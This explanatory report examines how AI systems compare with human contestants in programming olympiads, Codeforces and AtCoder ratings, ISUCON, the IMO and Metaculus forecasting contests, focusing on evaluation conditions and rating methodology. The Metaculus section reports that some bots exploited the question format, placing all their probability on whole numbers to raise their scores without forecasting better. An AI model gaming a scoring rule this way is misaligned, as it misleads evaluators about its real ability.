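The rule also explains the fourth place that *Nemotron-Cascade 2* claims for a small Nvidia model, which later solved ten of the twelve problems, eight of them within 100 submissions. A contestant who needed dozens of submissions for a problem would have a very large time penalty, and so would rank behind the other two teams with ten problems but still ahead of Tsinghua with nine.

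### A problem that no team solved

The ten problems Gemini solved included Problem C, which no university team solved. The task is to configure a network of ducts so that liquid fills every reservoir in a set as soon as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many settings and a program can't try them all.

Suppose two equal reservoirs are filled through ducts that have two basic settings. The first setting sends 4 litres a minute to reservoir A and 1 to reservoir B, and the second sends 2 to A and 3 to B. Partly opening the ducts allows any blend of the two. The job is finished when the slower reservoir is full, so the best blend is one quarter of the first setting and three quarters of the second, which gives both reservoirs 2.5 litres a minute.

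*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) explains how Gemini found another way to reach that number. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority, with the priorities adding up to 1, and valued each setting by adding up its flows, weighted by those priorities. If both priorities are 0.5, each setting is worth 2.5. If A's priority rises to 0.6, the first setting is worth 2.8, and if it falls to 0.4, the second is worth 2.6. So the lowest possible value of the better setting is 2.5, which equals the best flow from the blend. The minimax theorem guarantees that the two numbers agree.

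This helps because finding the best setting for given priorities is a standard problem. The best value also has a single minimum as the priorities change, so the program can compare two points, discard the part of the range that cannot contain the minimum, and repeat. Gemini had a working solution within half an hour.

The solution to Problem C is impressive and hard to describe as recall of an old answer, though the theorem and search method it uses are well known. But the failure of all 139 teams is weaker evidence of difficulty than it sounds, because the scoreboard shows that they made only four submissions to the problem between them. Teams can see which problems others are solving, and with so little time they usually avoid one that nobody has solved, so most of them probably never tried it seriously.

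Human teams solved both of the problems that Gemini missed. One team and Gemini together could therefore have solved all twelve.

### Different conditions for students, OpenAI and Google

OpenAI took part on site, in a separate AI track. The company said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that the ICPC's judge handled its submissions "identically and concurrently" with those of the students. Google's system worked remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the teams. Both companies had five hours.

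Gemini started ten minutes after the students, but this does not change its place. If Google counted the minutes from Gemini's own start, counting from the students' start would add ten minutes for each of the ten problems it solved. Its total would then be 777 minutes, still far ahead of Tokyo. In principle, Google's staff could have learned something from the scoreboard during the delay, but only one or two teams could have solved anything by then.

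Code sandboxes were not much of an advantage either, because students can also run their code. An OpenAI researcher told Willison that the company's models could compile and run their programs but had no internet access. Gemini's agents could run code too.

The main difference between the students and the AI systems is that each student team has only one computer. Google ran several agents on a problem at once. Each agent proposed solutions, tested them and built on the others' attempts. OpenAI has not said how many attempts it ran at once. A commenter on Codeforces inferred from OpenAI's closely spaced submission times that its system had worked on all the problems in parallel.

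Working on problems in parallel can greatly reduce the ranking time. Suppose a team solves ten problems one after another, taking 20 minutes over each. Its solutions are accepted at 20, 40, 60 minutes and so on up to 200, for a total of 1,100. A system that also takes 20 minutes per problem but works on all ten at once has ten acceptances at 20 minutes, for a total of 200. A real team's disadvantage is smaller because its three students can think about different problems at once, though they have to take turns at the keyboard. Gemini's 677 minutes against Tokyo's 1,116 is therefore weak evidence of which is quicker at a single problem.

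The number of problems solved is a fairer comparison, though extra attempts help there too. The ICPC also limits submissions only loosely, because it penalizes rejected ones only with added time. Neither company took much advantage of this. OpenAI made 20 submissions for the twelve problems it solved, and Gemini reportedly made 17 for its ten.

The ICPC seems to have lifted some other restrictions for OpenAI. Under a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings, one commenter quoted the organiser's announcement that OpenAI's team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment", and found this suspicious. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* relayed OpenAI's statement that it had competed under the same conditions as the students. Both descriptions can be true if "the same conditions" means the same problems, hours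 and judge, and the lifted restrictions concerned computers. A large model could not run on a contestant's workstation. But the quoted phrase does not identify the restrictions, and a list from the ICPC would have been more useful.

Google was more careful than most companies to say what the organiser had checked. Lin and Cheng wrote that the ICPC had confirmed their solutions as "complete and accepted", and added that its review did not cover the system, the processes or the underlying model. The confirmation establishes that ten programs passed the official tests, but not whether the agents wrote them without human help, how much computation they used, or what the model had seen in training. One Codeforces commenter took the two companies' announcements to mean that people at Google had used Gemini as an assistant while OpenAI's system was fully automatic, and another read them the opposite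 way. Lin and Cheng describe the agents as working on their own, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but the ICPC did not verify this.

The Baku results are still the latest because the ICPC has moved its next World Finals from November 2026 to April 2027, which also gives it more time to decide what it will check.

### Students as a human standard

Students at a championship have some advantages over other groups as a comparison for AI systems. They have trained for years and badly want to win. They all attempt the same new problems on the same day, and the organisers publish every result, including the bad ones. They also work under supervision, so their scores were achieved without AI help, which nobody can be sure of in an online contest any more.

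IOI contestants do not represent the best programmers, or even the 400 best of their own age. They are a sample of the strongest pupils from more than 90 countries, each of which normally sends four. In 2026 China's four won three golds and a silver and took first and third place, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). China very likely has other pupils who would have won medals, while some countries send pupils who score very little.

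Percentiles at the IOI are hard to interpret because the pupils who compete there have already beaten nearly everyone else in their own countries. OpenAI's 2024 system beat 49% of IOI contestants but 98% of competitors in simulated Codeforces rounds. The two contests differ in format, but most of that gap surely comes from who enters them. The same problem applies to benchmarks such as *LiveOIBench*, which compares 34 models with contestants at recent informatics olympiads.

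An ICPC team is an even more artificial standard, because its three students must share one keyboard, which no employer would require of good programmers. The rule tests teamwork, but it also lowers the number of problems that three people can solve in five hours. It therefore affects any claim about the limits of human ability, though not the claim that OpenAI's system beat every team in Baku under the ICPC's scoring rules.

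If a team of three former champions, each with a computer, attempted the next set of finals problems, the difference between their score and the best student team's would give some idea of how much the contestants' age and the shared keyboard lower the human standard.

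## Repeated entry in open contests, and ratings for machines

A system that enters one championship a year produces very few results. Open contests are far more frequent, and a system that kept entering the weekly rounds on Codeforces would soon have results against thousands of people on hundreds of problems. Sakana AI has done something like this at AtCoder. AI companies more often estimate a rating by simulating old contests, and the details of the simulation can shift the estimate by hundreds of points.

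### From results to a rating

Codeforces uses a version of the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. The difference between two competitors' ratings predicts how often each will finish ahead of the other. If A has the rating R<sub>a</sub> and B has R<sub>b</sub>, the probability that A finishes ahead is

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>b</sub> − R<sub>a</sub>)/400</sup>)

With equal ratings, E is one half. For a competitor rated 2,700 against one rated 3,300, the exponent is 600 ÷ 400, or 1.5. Since 10<sup>1.5</sup> is about 31.6, E is 1 ÷ 32.6, or about 3%. E depends only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction.

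After each round, the site compares each competitor's rank with the rank predicted from these probabilities. It raises the ratings of people who did better than predicted and lowers the ratings of those who did worse.

A model that never took part needs a different calculation. Researchers work out where its programs would have placed it in the final standings, then look for the rating that predicts this place. Suppose three people rated 2,000, 2,400 and 2,800 took part, and the model would have come second, with one person ahead of it. If the model's rating were 2,600, the chances of the three people finishing ahead of it would be about 3%, 24% and 76%. These add up to an expected 1.03 people ahead of the model, slightly more than one, so its rating must be slightly higher, about 2,610.

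This calculation fails at the extremes. If the model comes first, the three chances must add up to zero, which no finite rating can achieve. Researchers then need an extra rule, which matters most for a model that beats everyone. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the same problem at the other end of the scale. OpenAI simulated ten contests with ten attempts per problem. In about half the simulations the model solved nothing, which counted as a rating of 0. These zeros lowered the averages a lot, although GPT-4's best contest gave it a rating of around 1,300.

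### ALE-Agent's win at AtCoder

Sakana AI's ALE-Agent has its own AtCoder account and enters heuristic contests in real time, with AtCoder's permission. In the May 2025 contest, it rose from 82nd place to finish 21st by using a wider range of random changes in its simulated annealing.

It first won on 14 December 2025, in a four-hour contest with 804 human participants. Contestants had to plan production in a factory where some machines make apples and others make machines. A program that buys only apple machines does well early but badly later, because it misses the growth that comes from investing in machines that make machines, which works roughly like compound interest.

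Sakana AI reported that the agent submitted nothing for the first two hours, then immediately took the lead on the provisional leaderboard. It fought for the lead with a competitor called yosupo, regained it about half an hour later and kept it to the end. During the contest, the agent made 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, about 20 a minute in total. The total cost was about $1,300, including about $1,000 in model fees.

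Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, expected contestants to choose an overall plan by a simple method and then refine it with simulated annealing. ALE-Agent did roughly that, but its annealing could also rebuild large parts of a plan at once. Small changes rarely turn a plan built around one type of machine into a good plan built around another, because the plans in between are worse than both, but a large change can skip them. The agent also gave some value to machines that were not yet running, so that its early plans would include them.

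Nochide had thought the problem would be difficult for language models because it seemed to require insight from experiments, and he was "stunned" by the result. When he read the agent's logs, he did not find the insight he had expected. He still considered people better at the initial planning, and thought the agent had won by combining reasoning with an overwhelming number of trials. Yoichi Iwata, who runs AtCoder's heuristic contests, gave the agent's ideas more credit. He said that ALE-Agent had usually chosen methods the problem authors expected and carried them out very well, but this time it had gone beyond them.

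### First in the contest, 66th in the ranking

Sakana AI calculated that the win brought ALE-Agent's rating to 2,592, which would rank it 66th among active users. The rating is much less impressive than the win because it also counts the agent's other contests, in each of which at least one person beat it. Some of the 65 people ranked above it may not have entered in December. The agent could therefore beat 804 people in one contest and still be weaker than dozens of them over many contests.

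The rating also has a weakness, because it assumes that a competitor's skill changes slowly. That is reasonable for people, but ALE-Agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro in May, and by December it was using newer models from two companies and had a new mechanism for learning from its failed attempts. Its rating therefore averages the results of rather different systems and may be too low for the latest one. The win, on the other hand, may make that system look too strong, since four-hour contests suit it best. Entering the December version, unchanged, in ten more contests would have settled how strong it was.

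It is easier to get many results by using old problems. Sakana AI and AtCoder built the benchmark ALE-Bench from 40 past heuristic contests. Its software scores a program, finds where it would have ranked among the human contestants, and converts that rank into a rating-like performance value. In 2025, Sakana AI found that ordinary models, given four hours to improve their own programs, did about as well as the middle of the human field. ALE-Agent's average put it in the top 6.8%. That lies between its two live results that spring, which were in the top 16% and the top 2%, so the benchmark seems to have been a fair guide to live performance. A single old contest would have been a poor guide, since the agent's best program for one of them would have finished fifth.

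### Ratings for models that never competed

DeepMind's AlphaCode was an early system with an estimated Codeforces rating. Its developers placed its programs in the standings of past contests and calculated how its rating would have changed from one to the next. To check their arithmetic, they also recalculated the ratings of real participants. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), the results were within 15 points of the official ones. So the main source of error in such estimates is the decision about what place the model deserved, rather than the rating formula.

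Speed is one difficulty in rating a model, because points on Codeforces fall every minute and a company with enough processors can have its model attempt all the problems at once. For each problem that one of its o-series reasoning models solved, OpenAI gave the model the median score of the people who had solved it after the same number of failed attempts. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* points out that o3's real speed on a large cluster would have earned it a higher rating. OpenAI's choice was cautious, but the resulting rating describes a hypothetical competitor who solves what o3 solves at the pace of a typical successful human.

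By this method, OpenAI's ratings rose from 808 for GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, to 1,673 for o1 and 2,724 for o3. O3's rating would have put it among the top 200 active competitors, although the best human competitors still solved far more problems.

The harness raised some of these ratings considerably. OpenAI's specialised system for the 2024 IOI was rated 1,807 without a method for choosing among its programs. Discarding the programs that failed the public examples raised this to 2,092, and the full selection method raised it to 2,214. By the Elo formula, the system without selection would finish ahead of the same model with the full selection method only about 9% of the time.

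o3 also benefited from selection. On one problem from December 2023, only 6 of its 1,162 programs were correct. Ten programs chosen at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time. OpenAI's learned ranking put a correct program first, so the simulation credited o3 with solving the problem without a single failed attempt. This is a real ability of the whole system, but a user who asks the model for one program would nearly always get a wrong one.

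### Attempts, order and choice of problems

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much extra attempts raise a model's rating. The team, which included olympiad medallists, collected problems during live contests, before solutions could appear online. OpenAI had reported a rating of 2,719 for o4-mini with a terminal and several attempts. With one attempt and no tools, the model's highest setting reached 2,116.

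At the medium setting, o4-mini's rating rose from 1,793 with one attempt to 2,334 with ten. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues suspected that tools explained most of the remaining gap to OpenAI's figure, though they had not tested this directly. More attempts did not help with the hardest problems, rated above 3,000. Every version of o4-mini they tested in 2025 failed all of them.

They also calculated separate ratings for different kinds of problem. o4-mini-high was better than a grandmaster, one of the site's top titles, at problems about counting combinations. Its rating fell to around 1,500 on interactive problems, where a program exchanges messages with the judge while it runs. People's ratings varied less across kinds of problem. A single rating therefore describes a person better than it describes a model, and a model's rating depends more on which problems the researchers chose.

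The order of submissions also affects the score. Suppose a model writes three programs for the parcel problem and one is correct. If the model submits that one first, it gets full points, but if it submits it last, it loses 100 points for the two failures. A live entrant has to choose the order without knowing which program is correct, whereas someone running a simulation already knows.

In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the best and worst orders for five models in eight contests. The largest difference was 394 rating points. They also varied the contests and repeated the whole test.

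| What changed | Largest difference found | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Order of submissions | 394 points, in one contest | Qwen3 |
| Division of the contests | 1,122 points | DeepSeek v3.1 |
| Repeating the same eight contests | 349 points, on average | MiniMax-M2 |

Codeforces divides its rounds by the strength of the entrants, with the strongest in Division 1. DeepSeek v3.1 had a rating of 2,070 in Division 2 but only 948 in Division 4, which has the easiest problems. This is probably because good contestants solve nearly everything in an easy round, so one failure can drop a model hundreds of places, to a rank among people with low ratings.

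These are the largest differences. On average, the order of submissions changed DeepSeek v3.1's rating by 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 points with nine. Averaging over many contests also reduces the variation. If a model's rating varies by about 300 points from one contest to the next, its average over 14 independent contests varies by about 80. But the problem also affects the ratings that companies announce. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, first reported a rating of 2,029 for its model R1 and later gave 1,530 for the same version.

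Old problems also carry a risk of contamination. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues criticised CodeElo, an earlier benchmark that also rates models on Codeforces problems, for relying on archived problems that a model may have memorised. *LiveOIBench* tested for contamination in 403 problems from 14 informatics olympiads held between 2023 and 2025, and found minimal evidence of it. It compared models' results on problems from before and after the models' release, checked how familiar the tasks were, and looked for similarities between the models' code and existing solutions.

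*LiveOIBench* avoids most of the difficulties with ratings by reporting percentiles among the human contestants, but the number of attempts still matters. The open model gpt-oss-120b reached only the 60th percentile in *LiveOIBench* but earned a gold-medal score as part of Nvidia's GenCluster, which used thousands of attempts.

### How high the ratings are now

By early 2026, companies were reporting ratings above 3,000, the Legendary Grandmaster level. The conditions differed a good deal.

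| Model | Rating | Attempts per problem | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2,724 | Ten, best-looking first | 12 contests from December 2023 to August 2024 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 3,455 | One | 222 problems rated above 1,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3,206 | Ten, in random order | 114 problems from 14 contests |

Gemini's rating comes from a Codeforces post by dhuamanilu (2026), and the conditions from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026). The rating is higher than the 3,376 held by the tenth-ranked person on Codeforces that spring. Google DeepMind left out the easier problems, on which even strong contestants sometimes lose points. It is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the rating, but it makes the rating difficult to compare with a person's.

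DeepSeek dealt with the order of submissions more carefully. Its model wrote 32 programs for each problem, and the rating is an average over all the ways of choosing and ordering ten of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that this rating would rank the model 23rd among people on Codeforces. The same report gives OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a rating of 3,168 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 3,052. DeepSeek's lead of 38 points over GPT-5.4 means very little, since it corresponds to a 55% chance of finishing ahead under the rating formula. DeepSeek's model lost 287 points when run at a lower reasoning-effort setting.

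Gemini 3.1 Pro also has a rating of 2,887 on LiveCodeBench Pro, according to Codesota's leaderboard page *LiveCodeBench Pro*. That is 165 points below DeepSeek's figure for the same model. *Solvita* (2026) estimates a rating for its own system but warns that such an estimate is not an official account rating.

Results on different problems give more reason to doubt these ranks. The evaluation company Vals AI gives models past IOI problems inside a general-purpose coding agent. The model can run its own tests but gets no score until it has finished, and only its final program counts. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro and a later version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 52% of the points each. A gold medal has required at least 60% in each of the last three years, and a person ranked 23rd on Codeforces would be a strong favourite to win one. The comparison is a little harsh on the models, because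 IOI contestants see their scores and may submit 50 times. Even so, these models' high ratings seem to depend partly on having ten chances at each problem.

This doubt does not apply to the best models of late 2026. On 29 October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had full marks in Vals AI's test, at $5.31 and $6.50 per test respectively. The test included the 2026 IOI problems, which came out after the developers had trained the models. The best pupil at that contest scored 83%, and Nvidia's large harness scored 89%. These results largely support Noam Brown's prediction that a model alone might soon beat any harness.

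### Human contestants who use AI

A rating describes a competitor only in relation to the others. Suppose every person competing on AtCoder starts using an assistant that improves their performance by 200 rating points, while an AI system stays the same. The people's ratings will hardly change, since they have all improved equally, but the system's rating will gradually fall by about 200. If only some people use the assistant, the ratings of those who don't will fall too.

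When ALE-Agent won, AtCoder's rules for heuristic contests already broadly allowed generative AI for ideas and code. They prohibited automated use, such as having a model repeatedly improve a program based on its scores, but ALE-Agent did this by special permission. Its 804 opponents may therefore have used AI too, which makes the win more impressive but means the contest did not compare a machine with people working alone.

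AtCoder has since banned generative AI in its short heuristic contests, starting on 29 August 2026. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) explains that models can now develop ideas, write code and improve it from little more than the problem statement. The company was also concerned that people with more expensive AI plans would have an advantage.

Contestants may still translate the problem statement with a prescribed prompt and use certain code-completion tools, which suggest the next few lines as they type. AtCoder allows these tools because heuristic programs are long and the tools do little reasoning. It bans them in algorithm contests, where a contestant could describe a method in a comment and have the tool write the program.

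The ban should make human results a better baseline if contestants obey it, which is hard to check when they compete from home. The ban also makes ratings from before and after August 2026 less comparable, because a contestant who had relied heavily on AI may now do worse even if their programming skill hasn't declined.

AtCoder plans a Human Only division and a With AI division for its longer heuristic contests but has not set a date. If both divisions had the same problem, researchers could see how much AI adds to the results of people who know how to use it. The people who choose each division would probably differ, though, so a simple comparison of scores could mislead.

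AtCoder does not want to keep tightening the rules as models improve, because it expects that writing a lot of code without AI will become unusual. It is considering an official AI service with a fixed allowance for each contestant, which would make skill in using a limited amount of AI part of the contest.

### Contests open to agents

Other organisers, including those of the ICFP Programming Contest, have tried to design tasks that remain interesting when everyone has an agent. The ICFP contest lasts three days and was held for the 29th time in July 2026. Royalty (2026) wrote in *I'm running a programming contest* that it would be unsatisfying if the best strategy were to leave an agent running unattended for 72 hours.

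Royalty and three friends therefore invented a programming language called littleman. Its programs are two-dimensional drawings in which little men carry out instructions by walking over them, and exchange data through pipes. A new language removes the advantage AI systems get from having seen millions of existing programs, and the layout requires spatial reasoning. But the organisers also published a textbook for the language, which an agent can read as well as a person can. Predictions about what will be difficult for machines also have a poor record. Nochide misjudged the apple problem, and AtCoder's organisers misjudged the problem for their 2026 heuristic final.

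ISUCON, a Japanese contest in which teams have eight hours to speed up a slow web service, took the opposite approach and placed no limits on AI in 2026. In the review *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, whywaita (2026), one of the problem setters, explains that the setters included far more elements than in earlier years because they expected contestants to cope with them. The service was a photo-sharing network with users in Asia, Europe and America, and messages between the regions took about a tenth of a second.

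According to laiso's *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* (2026), the winner, a former chief technology officer known as kawasy, let a coding agent run for the full eight hours without intervening. Royalty had hoped to prevent this. kawasy had spent more than three months building and testing the agent's harness, partly on problems from past contests. laiso thought this preparation mattered more than the unattended run.

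The runner-up stayed a little more involved. *ISUCON2026 準優勝 参加記* (ichyo, 2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 prepared instructions and then mostly watching. The agent rewrote the service to keep nearly all its data in memory, and the score rose from 3,628 to 475,546. ichyo occasionally asked questions, such as why one server was idle, and some of them led to the next improvement.

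ISUCON still ranks teams of people, but the top two places are mainly evidence of how well the contestants prepared their agents, and only weak evidence of how well they can speed up a web service by hand. Anyone who used the 2026 scores as a human baseline for a new AI system would largely be comparing it with other AI systems.

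## Contests in mathematics and forecasting

A computer can check a program within seconds, which helps developers train models and helps harnesses choose what to submit. If AI systems win coding contests mainly for this reason, they should do worse in contests without automatic checking. At mathematics olympiads, people have to read and grade every proof, and in forecasting contests, the right answers don't exist until weeks or months later.

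### Gold-medal scores in 2025

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) must be under 20. They get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

Contestants at the olympiad have to prove their answers. Suppose a problem asks whether n² + n is even for every whole number n. A program could check the first billion numbers and find no exception, but that would earn almost nothing, because a proof has to cover every case. Here, n² + n equals n × (n + 1), and one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so their product is always even. Graders called coordinators read each proof against a marking scheme and can give part of the seven points for an incomplete one.

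In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each tested a reasoning model on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Both models scored 35 points by solving the first five problems and failing the sixth. Vatter, in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, notes that this tied them for 27th place with 46 students who had nearly full marks on the first five problems and at most one point on the sixth. The models' failures thus resembled those of students with the same score, whereas OpenAI's system at that summer's programming olympiad lost points on problems that many lower-ranked students solved.

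Both models worked in ordinary language under the students' time limits, without tools or internet access. A year earlier, Google's systems had reached a silver-medal score under much easier conditions. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems spent up to three days on some of them.

Google and OpenAI prepared their models differently. Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* reports that Google gave its model extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions and some hints on olympiad problems, and that the model explored several solutions at once. OpenAI said it had not optimised its model for the olympiad, but Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* describes a three-person OpenAI team that set out months earlier to use the olympiad's problems to train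 a model to write proofs. OpenAI may have meant only that it did not build the model solely for this contest.

Neither model was for sale. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* reported that researchers had tested three publicly available models and that none scored above 13 points; a bronze medal required 19.

### Who graded the proofs, and when OpenAI announced

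The olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score of 35 points and said the graders had found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow", according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. OpenAI had not entered officially. Former olympiad medallists reviewed its proofs instead, MWN Lifestyle reported.

This difference matters because OpenAI's score of 35 was the minimum for gold. If an official coordinator had deducted one point for a gap in a proof, the score would have earned silver. OpenAI published its solutions, so outsiders could look for such gaps, but they could not award official marks.

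OpenAI announced its score on a Saturday, two days before Google. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the olympiad's board had asked all AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that a board member had asked the company to wait only until after the award ceremony, which it did, and that nobody had asked for a later date. He also said that the olympiad had invited OpenAI to a version of the contest in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but never to one in ordinary language.

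Both accounts may be accurate, since Brown describes a conversation with one board member and Hassabis describes a request from the whole board. The dispute was about courtesy to the students and does not affect whether the proofs were correct.

### Tao's argument about conditions

That same weekend, the mathematician Terence Tao warned about such comparisons on the social network Mastodon. He asked readers to imagine an olympiad team of six pupils whose leader changes the rules. The leader might give them several days per problem, rewrite the problems in a more convenient form, or let them use the internet. The pupils might work together, with hints from the leader when they get stuck. The leader might then submit only the best of their six solutions, and quietly withdraw the team if none is good enough.

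The students would still produce every solution themselves, but a team that would not win even a bronze medal under the normal rules might win gold under some of these other rules.

Pooling six pupils' attempts can raise a score substantially. Suppose each pupil has a 20% chance of solving any given problem. Working alone, a pupil would solve 1.2 of the six problems on average, for about 8 points. If all six try every problem independently and the leader can recognise a correct proof, the team has a 74% chance of solving each problem. It would then average about 31 points, far above the 19 that earned bronze in 2025.

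Google's 2024 result involved extra days and rewritten problems, two of the changes on Tao's list. Its 2025 model still explored several solutions in parallel, which resembles the six pupils working together. Neither company appears to have published how much computation its 2025 attempt used.

Tao's argument shows that nobody can compare an AI system's score with a student's without knowing the conditions, not that the 2025 scores were inflated. It applies equally to coding contests, where allowing more submissions was enough to raise OpenAI's 2024 olympiad system from no medal to a gold-medal score.

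### Full marks in 2026

The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems, Celia and dots-note-3.0 respectively, got full marks on the 2026 problems, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants in Shanghai had perfect scores.

The companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and they sent their solutions to the olympiad's organisers for grading. Xiaohongshu said the rules strictly prohibited human intervention. Al Bayan's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يحقق العلامة الكاملة لأول مرة في أصعب مسابقة رياضيات عالمية* (2026) adds that the time limit was similar to the students'. These conditions rule out most of the changes on Tao's list, but not parallel attempts. Grading can establish that a proof is correct, but the public still depends largely on the companies to learn how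 the system produced it.

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, separately gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42 points. His test is weaker evidence because it was informal and announced on LinkedIn. Even so, the best score Gizmodo reported for a public model a year earlier was 13, and generous marking could hardly explain the 29-point difference.

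The olympiad is now too easy to show how good the best systems are. The best AI result rose from silver to full marks in two years, with no judge telling the systems during the contest whether a proof was right. Systems evidently don't need automatic judging during a contest to score highly, though developers may well have relied on it in training.

### Forty people and a model at MIT

The research group Epoch AI ran a contest in 2025 to measure how well people do on FrontierMath, its benchmark of about 300 problems. The easiest are at upper-undergraduate level, and some are hard even for winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Each has an answer that a computer can check, such as a whole number or a matrix. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that contests with answers like these usually require rather different skills from contests that ask for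 proofs.

About forty people, in eight teams of four or five, competed at MIT against OpenAI's o4-mini at its medium setting. Some were undergraduates with very strong competition records, and others had a PhD or were working towards one. The teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI.

| | Share solved | Problems out of 23 |
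|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 4.4 |
| o4-mini | 22% | 5 |
| All eight teams combined | 35% | 8 |

The model solved about half a problem more than the average team, and at least one team beat it by solving six. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the two sides as roughly level, and a contest of 23 problems is too small to support a more precise comparison.

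The combined score counts a problem as solved if any team solved it. That makes up for gaps in the teams' knowledge, since no team had an expert in all four advanced subjects. But it also gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. Epoch AI therefore put human performance on these problems between the two figures, at 20–30%.

Research-level problems made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of FrontierMath, so Epoch AI reweighted the results by difficulty to estimate human scores on the full benchmark. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. The same adjustment gave o4-mini an estimated 37%, but the model had scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the human estimates may also be much too high.

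This uncertainty now makes little difference, because models score far above the highest of these human estimates. They had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Epoch AI revised the problem set that June, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the revision could hardly explain a gap that large.

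The short time limit is a better reason for caution. A team of five that divided up the problems had about one person-hour for each. Survey respondents spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes on each problem. Models can now clearly outperform such teams over an afternoon, but nobody has measured how well the same people would do with a month.

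### Questions about the future

In a forecasting contest, entrants estimate the probabilities of future events. One question in early 2026 was whether OpenAI would file to go public by 15 March.

Forecasting contests avoid several weaknesses of coding contests. No model can have the answers in its training data, and nobody can leak them. Organisers score forecasts against actual events, so the result does not depend on a grader's judgement. They can also ask a hundred questions in a season, whereas an AtCoder heuristic final has a single problem.

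Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of professionals. For a yes-or-no question that turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the answer is no, the formula uses the probabilities each side gave to "no". Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 75%. The bots score −22 if the event happens and +47 if it doesn't. On average, they lose about 5 points per question if the true chance is 75% and gain about 5 if it is 60%. A single question can easily favour the worse forecaster, which is why the contest needs so many.

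### Ten professionals and ten bots

In the early 2026 comparison described in Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, bots answered 297 scored questions, and ten professionals chosen by Metaculus for their excellent records answered a random 99 of them. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked a team of ten bots based on their results on the questions the professionals did not answer, because choosing the best performers on the shared 99 would have rewarded luck.

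The professionals and the bots worked under different conditions. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had only the last hour and a half. But the bots had an advantage in how they entered forecasts. On a question about how many aircraft Airbus would deliver, a bot could put all its probability on whole numbers and none on the fractions in between. This raised its score without making it a better forecaster, and people could not easily do the same by clicking on a screen. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it noticed the problem.

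| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave a 57% probability to an outcome that occurred when the professionals gave it 70%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 69.8%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calls the summer gap statistically insignificant. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 93% of the time.

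In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. So the bots had closed most of the gap since 2025, but despite the tie, either side could still have been modestly better.

Human professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten in the summer season's individual ranking of all professionals and bots, down from nine of the top ten in spring. With 274 bots in the contest, one could easily have come first by luck, so the professionals' places at the top are impressive. The large number of bots did not help them as a team either, since the combined forecast of all 274 scored −12.08.

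### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate public contest that bots may also enter. AI systems took first and second place in September 2026, the first time an AI had won, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). A few weeks earlier, a bot called laertes had led the best human by about 40 points, according to the leaderboard in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

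This result can be consistent with the professionals' narrow lead in the other contest because the Cup ranks individuals from an open field, many of whom hardly take part. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But only 54 forecasters answered more than three quarters of the questions, and 33rd out of 54 is below the middle. A bot can answer every question without getting bored, which gives it an advantage in any ranking that rewards participation.

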